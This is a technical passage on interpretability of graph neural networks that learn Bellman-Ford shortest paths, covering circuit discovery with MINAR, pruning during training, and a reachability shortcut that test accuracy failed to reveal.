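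The straight-line assumption can fail when the network takes a minimum. In the patch above, node a originally gets its value of 3 from b, over an edge of weight 2. The gradient follows only this message, which was the smallest before the patch, so it predicts that removing the edge weight will lower the output to 1. The output actually falls to 0, because the message from the source is now the smallest. Such estimates can be rough in language models too. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between the estimated scores and the true effects of patching. The estimates still recovered known circuits about as well as slower methods did.

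A worse failure occurs when the gradient is zero. This happens in the earlier network that caps its messages with a neuron computing ReLU(x + w − 10). On the four-node graph, the first message that reaches a from the source is 4, so the neuron's input is −6, where the ReLU is flat. The score at node a is therefore zero, even though the neuron would strongly affect longer distances.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this problem with a version of integrated gradients that averages the gradient over several inputs spaced evenly between the normal and the corrupted one. With the 20 steps that He and colleagues used, there is one input where the source has a value of 50 and the edge to a has a weight of 3.8. The capping neuron's input is then 43.8 and its slope is 1, so the connection gets a non-zero score. The amount of computation rises in proportion to the number of steps.

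### One score for every copy of a neuron

The network applies the same weights at every node of a graph, so each neuron has a separate value at each node. A graph of 200 nodes therefore produces 200 scores for the same connection. MINAR averages these scores over the nodes, then over all the graphs, and only then takes the absolute value. This gives one score per connection and one circuit for all graphs. Effects in opposite directions can cancel in the averaging, so a connection that raises the loss at some nodes and lowers it at others may look unimportant.

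Choosing the connections with the highest scores can leave gaps, such as a neuron that receives values but sends them nowhere. MINAR avoids this by adding only complete paths. It takes the highest-scoring connection that isn't yet in the circuit, finds the path from an input to the output that passes through this connection and has the largest total score, and adds the whole path. It then repeats the procedure a chosen number of times. Since values flow through the network in one direction only, the best path is quick to find. (The search is dynamic programming again, with a maximum in place of the minimum.)

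He and colleagues compare this to path patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes as intervening on one path while leaving the rest of the network untouched. MINAR borrows the idea of complete paths, but it scores each connection separately and adds up the scores instead of intervening on the paths.

In an ideal Bellman-Ford network, three paths are enough. The first runs from the estimate (or the edge weight) through both layers to the output and has eight connections. The remaining inputs to the two additions each require one more connection, for a total of ten.

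### Ten connections out of 18,240

He and colleagues recovered a circuit of ten connections, the smallest number that the theorem for deep networks allows. They tested it by deleting all connections outside the circuit, and then by deleting only the circuit.

| Version of the network | Connections | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 18,240 | 0.0578 |
| Circuit alone | 10 | 0.0545 |
| Network with the circuit removed | 18,230 | 21,870.7 |

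The test set had 300 graphs of up to 200 nodes, including cycles, complete graphs, random graphs and trees. The circuit is slightly more accurate than the full network, presumably because the full network's small leftover weights only add error.

We can see what each connection does by tracing the four-node graph through a circuit of this shape. The weights below are invented for the example, with a scale factor of 0.8 between the layers.

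| Connection | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Estimate to the adding neuron of layer 1 | 0.8 |
| 2. Edge weight to the same neuron | 0.8 |
| 3. Adding neuron to message | 1 |
| 4. Smallest message to a neuron of the update function | 1 |
| 5. That neuron to the node's new feature | 1 |
| 6. Feature to the adding neuron of layer 2 | 1 |
| 7. Edge weight to the same neuron | 0.8 |
| 8. Adding neuron to message | 1 |
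| 9. Smallest message to a neuron of the update function | 1 |
| 10. That neuron to the output | 1.25 |

In layer 1, node a receives 0.8 · (0 + 4) = 3.2 from the source and at least 800 from everywhere else, so its feature becomes 3.2. The features of s, a, b and c are 0, 3.2, 0.8 and 800, which are the one-step distances multiplied by 0.8. In layer 2, node a receives four messages: 3.2 from itself, 0 + 0.8 · 4 = 3.2 from s, 0.8 + 0.8 · 2 = 2.4 from b and 800.8 from c. The smallest is 2.4, and connection 10 turns it into 3. Node c gets its smallest message, 3.2 + 0.8 = 4, from a and outputs 5. The full output is 0, 3, 1 and 5, which is correct.

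No connection in the circuit carries a node's old features directly to the update function, because the self-loop makes that route unnecessary.

He and colleagues trained the same network from four other random starting points and found circuits that do the same thing with different neurons. The circuit had the same shape in all five runs, and the positions of its neurons within a hidden layer don't matter because neurons in the same layer are interchangeable.

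### What the test of removal shows

The error of 21,871 is weaker evidence that the network needs the circuit than it appears. It is so large mainly because the error formula divides by the network's output at each node, so an output close to zero contributes an enormous number. For a graph with 100 nodes, a total of 21,871 is about 219 per node, which corresponds to outputs around 1/220 of the correct distance. Removing the circuit therefore made the outputs collapse towards zero.

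Deleting any one of the eight connections on the main path would do the same. For example, if connection 6 is missing, every node's message to itself in layer 2 is 0, the smallest value a message can have. A badly wrong circuit could therefore pass the removal test as long as it contained one of the eight.

Removal also puts a network in a state that may never occur in normal use, so the network can break even when the deleted part was unimportant. For this reason, Hanna and colleagues repeat earlier advice against setting activations to zero and prefer to substitute values from a corrupted input. Substitution would lead to the same conclusion here, because the network would output 0 at every node if every connection in an exact circuit carried its value from the corrupted graph.

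The result for the circuit alone is much harder to explain away, because putting a network in an unnatural state can easily ruin its answers but is unlikely to produce correct shortest-path distances on 300 graphs by accident. He and colleagues also made the test strict by keeping only the ten selected weights. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, point out that most circuit studies instead keep every outgoing connection of the selected components. In their experiments on language models, this looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. For the shortest-path network, it would have kept 649 connections instead of ten.

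Neither test checks what each connection does. One could check this by deleting a single weight and comparing the outputs with a prediction. Without connection 7, the four-node graph should give 0, 0, 0 and 4, the same numbers as in the patching example. Without connection 2, it should give 0, 0, 0 and 1. These specific errors would be better evidence for the proposed roles than a large total error.

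### A search for a known answer

Nerem and colleagues had already proved how many weights the smallest network needs and how they must be arranged, so He and colleagues knew what their search should find, which is useful when testing a new method. Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery* credits ACDC, an earlier automatic method, mainly with the idea that researchers can judge such methods against known circuits. In language models, the known circuits come from human analysis, which Syed and colleagues describe as an imperfect standard, while the standard for the shortest-path network comes from a proof.

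But the test was an easy one. He and colleagues also ranked the connections by the size of their weights alone, with no corrupted graphs and no gradients, and this found the same ten. The L1 penalty had already pushed nearly all the other weights close to zero, so there was little left for a sophisticated search to do. The result confirms that MINAR gets a simple case right, but it can't show that attribution scores are better than sorting the weights. (In a less sparse network trained on seven tasks, weight size alone did worse for most tasks.)

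Only the simple gradient method missed the smallest circuit, needing 12 connections. It measures how strongly the loss would respond to a change in each weight, which can be large even for a weight of zero. The two extra connections may be those that carry a node's old features into the update functions, where both ends are active but the weight does nothing.

Gradient descent arrived at the arrangement the theorem predicts, but this is an experimental result that the theorem did not guarantee. The theorem applies only if the absolute errors at all training nodes add up to less than 1/(2S), which is 0.05 for this network. He and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0001, and the training set has at least 71 nodes. If the mean is taken over nodes, the squared errors add up to at least 0.0071, so the absolute errors add up to at least √0.0071, or about 0.084. Even if 0.0001 was rounded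 up from 0.00005, the absolute errors add up to at least about 0.06. The full network is therefore slightly outside the theorem's range, and the theorem would cover the ten-connection circuit only if the circuit fits the training graphs better than the full network does.

### A minimum that the network had to learn

In an earlier version of the study, He and colleagues left out the self-loops, so the minimum over neighbours did not include the node itself. The update function had to compare the node's own estimate with that minimum. The architecture has no built-in operation for this comparison, because the update function contains only weights, biases and ReLUs.

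The trained network did learn it. Write x for the best offer from the neighbours and y for the node's own estimate. The circuit uses the identity

min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y).

If the best offer is 6 and the node already has 4, the ReLU outputs 2 and the result is 6 − 2 = 4. If the best offer is 3, the ReLU's input is −1, so it outputs 0 and the result is 3.

He and colleagues published the weights of the neuron that computes the correction, the part to be subtracted from x:

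correction = 0.9620 · ReLU(0.5905·x − 0.6102·y).

When the ReLU is active, this equals 0.5681·x − 0.5870·y. A later weight has to divide it by 0.5681 before subtracting it, and the result is then

x − ReLU(x − 1.033·y) = min(x, 1.033·y).

When a node's own estimate is 4 and it receives an offer of 3, the ReLU's input is 1.77 − 2.44, which is negative, so the result is exactly 3. With an offer of 6, the correction is 0.9620 · (3.543 − 2.441) = 1.060. Dividing this by 0.5681 gives 1.87, so the result is 6 − 1.87 = 4.13 instead of 4. The circuit therefore computes a minimum, but treats the node's own estimate as 3.3% longer than it is. This may not be a real error. If the aggregation function also makes every offer 3.3% too long, both values are on the same scale and a later weight can correct them together.

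The circuit has 17 connections. Alone, it has a test error of 0.0599, compared with 0.0642 for the full network. One arrangement with exactly 17 connections is consistent with He and colleagues' description. On the four-node graph, with exact weights, this arrangement would compute the following values.

| | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (y) | 0 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Best offer in step 1 (x) | 1001 | 4 | 1 | 1001 |
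| Correction, ReLU(x − y) | 1001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Own estimate after step 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1000 |
| Best offer in step 2, from uncorrected x | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Output, the smaller of the last two rows | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

In this arrangement, layer 1 stores x and the correction as two separate features, and layer 2 sends only the uncorrected x to the neighbours. The result is still correct, even though the source now sends 1001 instead of 0. The uncorrected values are the lengths of the shortest walks with exactly one edge, so each node's best offer in step 2 is the length of its shortest walk with exactly two. The node then compares this offer with its own corrected estimate, which covers the walks with one edge or none. The comparison therefore covers all walks with at most two edges, as two Bellman-Ford steps should.

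The corrections therefore matter only at the node itself, in the last update function, where He and colleagues say the network can subtract them. The number of connections is also consistent with this. Layer 1 needs three connections to add the estimate and the edge weight and pass on the sum, and five to store x and the correction. Layer 2 needs three for its addition and six for the final comparison.

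This circuit is better evidence for automatic discovery than the one with ten connections, because the proof by Nerem and colleagues assumes self-loops and doesn't show how a network could find shortest paths without them. The search identified the connections, but He and colleagues then had to work out by hand from the weights that some of them compute a minimum.

### Fewer connections, same accuracy

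Training lasted for 20,000 epochs, each a single pass through the training set. The network with self-loops reached a low error on the large test graphs after about 1,000 epochs, at almost the same time as its training error levelled off. But when He and colleagues ran only the ten weights that would later form its ten-connection circuit, the test error stayed high until about epoch 3,000.

The calculation must therefore have depended on other connections in the meantime. He and colleagues applied MINAR to saved copies of the network and found sufficient circuits at each stage.

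| Stage of training | Connections in the circuit | Test error of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| Epoch 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| Final circuit, in place by epoch 3,000 | 10 | 0.0545 |

The network could extrapolate long before its weights became easy to read. Test error alone gave no reason to train beyond epoch 1,000, but the circuit at that point was still seven times larger than necessary.

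The L1 penalty explains the direction of this change. The penalty is larger when several coordinates share a computation, so concentrating the computation in fewer coordinates still lowers the loss after the errors have become small.

The optimizer's step size helps explain why this takes so long. He and colleagues trained on the full set at once, so each epoch had only one update. AdamW typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate, here 0.001, per update. A weight of 0.5 therefore needs about 500 epochs to reach zero, even if every update pushes it in the same direction. The same limit may also favour a spread-out solution at first, because many small weights can add up to a correct sum after slight adjustments, whereas the ten weights of the final circuit have to grow to around 1.

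The sizes of the early circuits are less certain than the count of ten. A theorem rules out anything smaller than ten, but the 73-connection circuit is only what one search procedure found. Ranking the connections differently might have produced a smaller circuit, or a different one of the same size. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of copying a word from earlier in the text. Repeated searches in the same model, with similar inputs, returned circuits with different connections that did the same computation. Searches of the shortest-path network could also return different circuits while several groups of neurons still share the computation, but not once only ten non-negligible weights are left.

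Pruning took even longer in the network without self-loops. At epoch 10,000 its circuit had 20 connections, and the final 17 were not enough on their own until around epoch 18,000. The three lost connections ran to and from one neuron that had helped compare x with y. A second neuron took over its share of the comparison.

### Comparison with grokking

Researchers call it grokking when a network fits its training set but performs badly on new examples for a long time, then suddenly does well on them. Several explanations give an important role to regularization, such as a penalty on the weights that gradually pushes the network from a memorized solution toward a general one.

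The shortest-path network shows a different kind of delay. The full network did well on new graphs as soon as it fitted the training set, so its performance shows no grokking. Only the ten weights that later formed the circuit improved late. They had previously done only part of the calculation, and training then moved a calculation the network could already do into fewer weights. A plot of these ten weights' test error without the full network's curve would wrongly suggest that the network discovered the algorithm late.

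He and colleagues contrast this with what Li and colleagues called "vestigial circuits" in 2025, which are parts of a network that memorize training examples or follow rules that fail on new data. Vestigial circuits form alongside the general solution, and regularization later removes them. In the shortest-path network, the connections that disappeared had been part of the general solution.

The evidence supports this account for at least some of the 63 extra connections, because the other ten did not work without them, but it doesn't show that all 63 contributed. MINAR adds complete paths in order of score without checking that each connection is needed, so a few could have encoded something about the training graphs that did no harm on the test set. Deleting the 63 one at a time at epoch 1,000, and measuring the errors on the training and test graphs separately, would help to identify these.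 Deleting a connection that stores a training example should increase the errors only on the training graphs, while deleting one that carries part of the sum should increase them on both.

He and colleagues conclude that good results on new data, even on much larger graphs, do not show that a network is ready for model compression, which replaces it with a smaller network that behaves the same way. At epoch 1,000, deleting all but the ten final connections would have ruined the shortest-path network, but after another 2,000 epochs with the penalty, the same deletion made it slightly more accurate.

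## A shortcut for reachability that test accuracy did not reveal

The ten-connection circuit was the one the theorem predicted. He and colleagues then got a less expected result when they trained a similar network to output both each node's shortest-path distance and whether the source can reach the node within two steps. The network got reachability right on practically every test node, but its circuit computes the distance and checks whether it is small instead of searching the graph.

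A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on the available data without performing the intended computation. Many shortcuts rely on a loose correlation. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes one for deciding whether a path joins two nodes. In typical random graphs, two nodes that both have many edges are usually connected, so a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) can do well by counting edges. But in a graph made of two separate dense clusters, this rule would wrongly predict a path between nodes in different clusters. The reachability shortcut this section examines is harder to notice because distance and reachability are logically related.

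### Two tasks in one network

Breadth-first search marks the source, then repeatedly marks every neighbour of a marked node. With r(v) = 1 for a marked node and 0 for an unmarked one, a step is

r′(v) = max over u in N(v) of r(u).

Edge weights do not affect which nodes each step marks. In the four-node graph (edges s–a of weight 4, s–b of weight 1, a–b of weight 2 and a–c of weight 1), the first step marks a and b, and the second marks c. If we attach a fifth node, e, to c with an edge of weight 1, e stays unmarked after two steps because it is three edges from the source.

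He and colleagues gave each node two input features, the usual starting distance (0 at the source and 1000 elsewhere) and the starting state of the search (1 at the source and 0 elsewhere). They also included a second output, a reachability score. These additions brought the network to 18,432 connections, 192 more than before.

The training loss for distances was still the squared error. For reachability, He and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, which converts a score z into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that the node is reachable. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. A positive score therefore means "reachable". About 91% of the training nodes were reachable, so they weighted the two classes equally to keep the network from achieving a low loss by always answering "reachable". They also multiplied the reachability loss by 25, because the squared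 error and the L1 penalty otherwise dominated training.

The test set needed unreachable nodes too, but most of its graphs have few or none. In a complete graph, every node is one edge from the source. In a large random graph where half of all pairs are joined, almost every node is within two edges of the source. He and colleagues therefore included binary and ternary trees of depth 3 and 4. A ternary tree of depth 4 has 121 nodes, and with the source at the root, 108 of them are more than two edges away. With the trees included, about 18% of all test nodes were unreachable.

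| Version of the network | Connections | Distance error | Reachability accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 18,432 | 0.0519 | 1.00 |
| Circuit alone | 11 | 0.0499 | 0.9831 |
| Network with the circuit removed | 18,421 | 58,038 | 0.8198 |

Without its circuit, the network classifies every node as reachable, so the last accuracy, 81.98%, is just the share of test nodes that are reachable.

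### One connection more than Bellman-Ford

Two steps of Bellman-Ford need ten connections, which leaves only one for reachability. He and colleagues read its weight from the trained network and found

score = −0.2927 · (internal distance) + 2.6463.

The internal distance is the value of the neuron in the last update function that also supplies the distance output. The eleventh connection carries this value to the reachability output with a negative weight, and the constant is the output's bias. No connection in the circuit starts at the search feature.

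The equation also explains the result of removing the circuit. Without the eleventh connection, the score is almost entirely the bias, which is positive, so the network classifies every node as reachable. Deleting that one connection should therefore lower the accuracy about as much as deleting all eleven.

A min-aggregation network could have done a proper search. It would first replace r with 1 − r, so that the source has 0 and every other node has 1, and then take the minimum over neighbours in each layer. (This is a Bellman-Ford step with all edge weights set to zero.) The search would need eight connections, four in each layer, in addition to the ten for distances. Reading reachability from the distance takes only one, so the L1 penalty favours it. He and colleagues repeated the training from four other starting points and found circuits that work the same way with different neurons.

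### A distance beyond which the rule fails

The score is zero at an internal distance of 2.6463/0.2927, or about 9.04. Above this distance, the circuit classifies a node as unreachable, even if the node is next to the source. He et al. don't report this failure, which is an inference from their equation.

The five-node graph shows the effect. The table assumes that the internal distance equals the true one.

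| | s | a | b | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step distance | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1000 |
| Score | 2.65 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 1.18 | −290 |
| Distance with every edge weight doubled | 0 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 1000 |
| Score with every edge weight doubled | 2.65 | 0.89 | 2.06 | −0.28 | −290 |

With the original weights, all five answers are right. Doubling the weights doesn't change which nodes the source can reach, but the score of c becomes negative.

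In the trained network, the internal distance may be a scaled version of the true one. The distance output multiplies the neuron's value by a final weight, so the crossing lies at a true distance of 9.04 times that weight. If the weight were 1.25, as in the invented circuit of the previous section, the crossing would be at 11.3. He and colleagues do not state the weight. The L1 penalty discourages very unequal weights along a path, so as a rough estimate, the final weight is probably close to 1 and the crossing close to 10. They say that the test graphs have random edge weights but do not give the range.

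A crossing near 10 is surprisingly low, since unreached nodes have an internal distance of around 1000 and a much higher threshold would still exclude them. With a slope of 0.02 instead of 0.2927, an unreached node would still score about −17, and every reachable node except the source would score higher than it does now. Both the reachability loss and the L1 penalty would fall. Something in the training data probably kept the slope steep. In the training graphs as Nerem and colleagues define them, the source reaches every node within two steps, but He and colleagues count about 9% of their training nodes as unreachable and do not say which ones. If some of these nodes had moderate distances, the network would have needed a low threshold to classify them as unreachable.

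### The circuit's errors on the test set

The circuit alone misclassifies 1.69% of the test nodes, which suggests that the failure already occurs in the test set. The circuit is very unlikely to misclassify an unreachable node, because an internal distance near 1000 gives a score in the negative hundreds. The errors must then be reachable nodes with an internal distance above the crossing, or about one in fifty reachable nodes. This is again an inference, which could be checked by listing the misclassified nodes with their distances.

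The full network classifies nearly all of these nodes correctly, so some of the 18,421 connections outside the circuit must help. A node with an internal distance of 12, for example, has a score of −0.87 in the circuit, so a few small weights that together add 0.9 would be enough to correct it.

These leftover connections weaken the claim that the network's answer depends entirely on the distance. They might add the same constant to every score, which would only move the crossing further out, or they might carry a faint signal from the search feature, in which case the full network uses some information that the circuit ignores. Setting the search feature to zero at every node, while leaving the distances alone, would distinguish these cases. If the full network's accuracy stayed at 1.00, the search feature would be irrelevant on this test set.

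Neither case would protect the network at long distances. The search feature is 0 or 1 on every graph, so a signal that depends on it alone can't keep growing with the edge weights. The distance term, however, falls by 0.2927 for every unit of internal distance. At an internal distance of 100, the leftover connections would have to add more than 26 to the score. The prediction for the full network is therefore the same as for the circuit, but we don't know its exact crossing point.

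### Sensible reuse with a badly placed threshold

He and colleagues call this severe shortcut learning. It could also be described as efficient reuse, because a finite distance implies reachability. If the unreached value β is large enough, checking whether the estimate is below β is a correct test for reachability, and a programmer who already had the distances would not run a second search.

The trained network uses the same kind of test with a much lower threshold. A slope of 0.0053 with the same bias would put the threshold near 500. If the distances were exact, the network would then be right on every graph whose edge weights add up to less than 500. It would still have the same eleven connections and ignore the search feature, so the low threshold is a more serious fault than the reuse.

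Even a well-placed reachability threshold fails if all edge weights are multiplied by a large enough number, because the threshold is fixed in the network's own weights and every non-zero distance will exceed it. Raising β keeps the distance output usable with larger edge weights, but it doesn't change the reachability threshold. A circuit that used the search feature would give the same answers at every scale because it wouldn't use edge weights.

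The shortcut works as well as a search if all distances stay well below the crossing. But a user who sees the accuracy of 1.00 on graphs of up to 200 nodes, more than thirty times the size of any training graph, may wrongly assume that the network has learned to search and will work with any edge weights.

### Why a large test set missed it

A test can distinguish two rules only where their answers differ. A search and a distance threshold differ only at reachable nodes beyond the crossing, so adding other nodes to the test set does not help distinguish them.

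Larger graphs can make such nodes rarer. In a complete graph with 200 nodes and edge weights spread evenly between 0 and 10, each node has one direct edge from the source and 198 routes with two edges. The shortest of these 199 routes has an average length of about 0.8. In a tree, each node has only one route from the source, and a route with two edges has an average length of 10. A small tree can therefore contain more nodes beyond the crossing than a large complete graph. The test set included trees to supply unreachable nodes, but trees are also the graphs most likely to have long distances to reachable nodes.

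He and colleagues say that even a large test set of graphs unlike those in training does not reveal the shortcut. That is true of the full network's accuracy on the graphs they used, but different edge weights could have exposed it. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* describes a shortest-path experiment that trained on weights between 1 and 5, then tested on both the same range and weights up to 10. Its random graphs had 50 to 70 nodes, and alternative routes would still keep many distances short. A stricter test of the reachability network would multiply all the weights in the existing trees by 10, then by 100, while keeping β above the total. The correct reachability answers would stay the same, so any drop in accuracy would come from a dependence on distance.

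The score of 1.00 still rules out many other explanations. A network that always answered "reachable" would have scored 0.8198, and one that ignored the position of the source would have failed on the trees. But the score can't distinguish the intended algorithm from other rules that give the same answers on every node in the test set. The circuit showed which input the answer depends on, and therefore which input to vary. A path with two edges of weight 100 would be a more informative test than another 300 random graphs. The far node is two steps from the source, but if the internal distance equals the true one, the circuit gives that node a score of about −56.

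## What made these networks legible

He and colleagues could write the reachability shortcut as one short equation because they could read their network's weights as the steps of a stated rule and check that reading by deleting connections. Few trained networks are this legible, and the shortest-path networks had several advantages at once. Their architecture included a minimum, and the algorithm needs only one number per node. Training penalised individual weights and used hand-picked graphs with exact labels. The networks usually learned a single task, and the researchers knew the algorithm beforehand. Experiments have varied some of these conditions one at a time, but others have never been tested separately.

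### The built-in minimum

Nerem and colleagues combined messages by taking their minimum, to match Bellman-Ford, and all the legible networks described so far do the same. Removing the self-loops took only the comparison with the node's own estimate out of this step. The network learned that comparison with a circuit of 17 connections instead of ten, and He and colleagues could still read it. A network can therefore learn to compare two values and stay legible. Learning to pick the smallest of any number of messages is harder, because the update function receives them only after the layer has combined them.

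In *Neural Status Registers* (2020), a graph network learned how to combine messages, using a unit designed for comparing numbers. Earlier graph networks combined them with a fixed maximum or minimum. The researchers supplied the correct messages (estimate plus edge weight) and, during training, the correct distances from the previous step. The trained models worked on larger graphs and larger edge weights. Relaxation consists of adding edge weights to distance estimates and choosing the smallest result, and these experiments show that a network can learn either part when the other is supplied. None of them involved training a network to learn both parts and then examining its weights.

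A network could use a maximum instead of a minimum if it negated its messages, as Mirjanić and colleagues pointed out for their network without ReLUs. A network with ReLUs can't send negative messages, so its aggregation function would have to subtract each candidate distance from a constant. With a constant of 100, candidates of 4, 4, 3 and 1001 become 96, 96, 97 and 0. The maximum is 97, and the update function recovers 100 − 97 = 3. If the shortest distance is above 100, every message is 0 and the network wrongly outputs 100. A penalised network with a maximum might be perfectly legible, but its weights would implement a Bellman-Ford step that works only for a limited range of distances.

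The general guarantee of Wittig and colleagues doesn't cover networks that sum their messages. It requires a finite training set that contains something similar to every possible input. A layer that sums messages can count a node's neighbours, and this count rises without limit in complete graphs of growing size. Any measure of similarity that limits how much the count can differ between similar graphs must place these graphs at least a fixed distance apart, so no finite set comes close to all of them. Means, maxima, minima and suitably normalised sums avoid the problem. A network with sums may still be able to learn shortest paths, even though the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

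*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* argued that graph networks are accurate on unfamiliar inputs when the architecture supplies the non-linear part of an algorithm and leaves only a linear part to learn. None of these studies tested whether legibility also depends on the minimum, which would require training the two-layer network with a sum or a maximum instead of the minimum, keeping the same graphs and penalty, and examining the weights that remain.

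### One number per node

Bellman-Ford stores a single distance at each node, but a network can have room for more features and still be legible. The main network of Nerem and colleagues had room for eight features between its layers, and it used only one when trained with the penalty.

A narrow connection between layers is not enough either. Nerem and colleagues also trained a version with only one feature between layers, and it was still less accurate without the penalty than with it. Its hidden layers had 64 neurons each, so it could still spread every addition over many neurons. The five-parameter network was narrow everywhere, and its weights reached the predicted values without a penalty.

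The network without self-loops apparently stored two numbers per node, which made its circuit harder to interpret but still legible. Two numbers are very few, though, and these experiments don't show how quickly circuits become harder to interpret as an algorithm's state grows.

### The penalty and the neurons

The penalty has the clearest test, because Nerem and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether they used it. The weights approached the sparse Bellman-Ford solution only with the penalty. The five-parameter network shows that the penalty is not strictly necessary, but a large network needs something to replace the constraint that having few parameters places on a small one.

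The networks' legibility is related to how many sets of weights compute the same function. Suppose one neuron computes x + w, with weights of 1 on both inputs, and passes the result on with a weight of 1, while a second neuron is unused. If we rotate this pair by 45 degrees, both neurons compute 0.71(x + w) and pass their results on with a weight of 0.71. The output is the same, since 0.71 · 0.71 + 0.71 · 0.71 is 1 apart from rounding.

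| | One neuron | Rotated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 3 | 4.24 |
| Sum of squared weights | 3 | 3 |

In a purely linear network, every such rotation leaves the output unchanged, so there would be no reason to expect a single neuron to mean anything. A ReLU rules out many rotations. For example, it turns the pair (3, −3) into (3, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (4.24, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −3). The coordinatewise minimum rules out other rotations, as the earlier example with messages (4, 1) and (1, 4) showed. Individual neurons are therefore natural units in these networks, a property researchers call a privileged basis.

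But a privileged basis doesn't rule out the rotated pair in the table. Both of its neurons hold positive multiples of the same candidate distance, so the ReLU changes nothing and both minima come from the same neighbour. The architecture discourages mixing different quantities but allows any number of copies of the same quantity. The L1 penalty removes the extra copies, because it is lower when one neuron holds the distance than when two do.

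The training history fits this account. The ReLUs and the minimum were there from the start, but the circuit shrank from 73 connections to 10 only as training with the penalty continued. He and colleagues also credit the penalty with aligning the network's internal quantities with single neurons. They contrast this with language models, where such quantities often don't match single neurons.

A penalty on squared weights is a useful comparison because it does not favour single neurons. Wittig and colleagues tested one on shortest paths, alongside plain L1 and the weighted L1 penalty from their theorem. The table gives the test error and its variation over three runs.

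| Penalty | 64 nodes | 256 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted L1 | 0.0032 ± 0.0002 | 0.0033 ± 0.0002 | 0.0033 ± 0.0002 |
| Plain L1 | 0.0061 ± 0.0010 | 0.0054 ± 0.0010 | 0.0056 ± 0.0009 |
| L2 (squares) | 0.0336 ± 0.0503 | 0.0343 ± 0.0510 | 0.0369 ± 0.0557 |

With L2, the error varies across runs by more than its average. Two good runs with errors near 0.005 and one bad run near 0.09 would produce numbers like these, so L2 may often lead to an accurate network. Wittig and colleagues compared only the errors. Finding an accurate L2 network that spreads the addition over dozens of neurons would show that the conditions for legibility differ from those for accuracy.

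### Chosen graphs and exact labels

None of these studies trained the same penalised network on randomly chosen graphs and then tried to read it. The proofs show that without some of the training paths, a ten-weight network could fit the data while counting some edges at five times their length. That network would be as easy to read as the correct one, but its rule would be wrong. The reachability shortcut is a real example of a legible rule that fails on some graphs. The choice of graphs seems to affect which rule the network learns more than whether anyone can read it.

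The exact set of graphs may also matter less than the first theorem suggests. For two steps, Wittig and colleagues need only three paths, while Nerem and colleagues need 18 graphs. However, the edge weights in the Wittig set grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Noise could affect legibility more directly. All the labels were exact, so the sparse solution could fit them perfectly and extra weights could not improve the fit. Suppose one label out of 71 were wrong by 0.5. Ignoring that error would add 0.25/71, or about 0.0035, to the mean squared error. He and colleagues used a penalty of 0.001 per unit of absolute weight, so extra weights that fitted the wrong label would lower the loss if their absolute values added up to less than 3.5. With many wrong labels, the network might keep a separate group of weights for each. A stronger penalty would remove them but would also shrink the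 weights that calculate the shortest paths. Nobody has measured how much noise the labels could contain before training stopped producing the ten-connection circuit.

### One task and a known algorithm

Adding reachability as a second task left the network legible, with 11 connections instead of 10. But the network could get the second answer from the first, so two unrelated tasks would be a better test. The network that He and colleagues trained on seven tasks was much less sparse, but it also used a maximum and 10,000 random training graphs per task, so the number of tasks may not explain the difference.

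The researchers used their knowledge of the Bellman-Ford algorithm to guide their choice of the minimum, to supply training graphs in intermediate states of the algorithm, and to decide what to look for in the weights. The input also has to mark the source, because no method can measure distances from an unknown starting point. When Wittig and colleagues removed this mark, the test error rose from about 0.003 to between 0.82 and 0.99.

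Only the third use of this knowledge involves reading the network, and it may not be essential even for that. The intended method for reachability was a search, but He and colleagues found a different rule by inspecting one weight and one bias. They could do this because the circuit was tiny and they already understood the other ten connections. None of these studies tried the more convincing blind test of giving the weights to someone who doesn't know the task and seeing whether that person can name the algorithm.

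### Shortest paths in a transformer

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) studied shortest paths in a network with almost none of these advantages. They trained two-layer transformers on graphs of three to ten nodes. The edges had no weights, so a shortest path was one with the fewest edges. The model received each graph as a text list of edges and nodes, followed by a source and a target, and had to write out the nodes of a shortest path one by one. The researchers used about a million training examples, renumbering the nodes and shuffling the edges each time. The model was right 99.42% of the time on graphs it had not seen. One layer was not enough to learn the task.

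Cohen and colleagues found no evidence of dynamic programming. They propose that the model places each edge in an abstract space, near the edges that are close to it in the graph, and then moves towards the target.

Their explanation uses the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and joins two of these nodes if the original edges share an endpoint. In the four-node graph from earlier, without its weights, the edges are s–a, s–b, a–b and a–c. Its line graph therefore has four nodes, and it joins every pair except s–b and a–c.

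The positions come from a matrix called the normalised Laplacian, which has a row and a column for each node of the line graph. Its entries are 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) where nodes i and j are joined, and 0 elsewhere. Here dᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per node, that the matrix only scales by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues tend to give similar numbers to nodes that are close together. With k eigenvectors, each edge of the original graph gets k coordinates.

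Cohen and colleagues call their method Spectral Line Navigation. At each step it takes all the edges at the current node and all the edges at the target, finds the closest pair, and moves along the edge from the current node. For the four-node graph, the eigenvector with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue gives these positions:

| Edge | Position | Distance from a–c |
|---|---|---|
| s–b | 0.71 | 1.41 |
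| s–a | 0 | 0.71 |
| a–b | 0 | 0.71 |
| a–c | −0.71 | 0 |

To get from s to c, the method measures how far the edges s–a and s–b are from a–c, the only edge that touches c. Since s–a is closer, it moves to a. One of the edges at a is a–c, at distance 0, so it moves to c.

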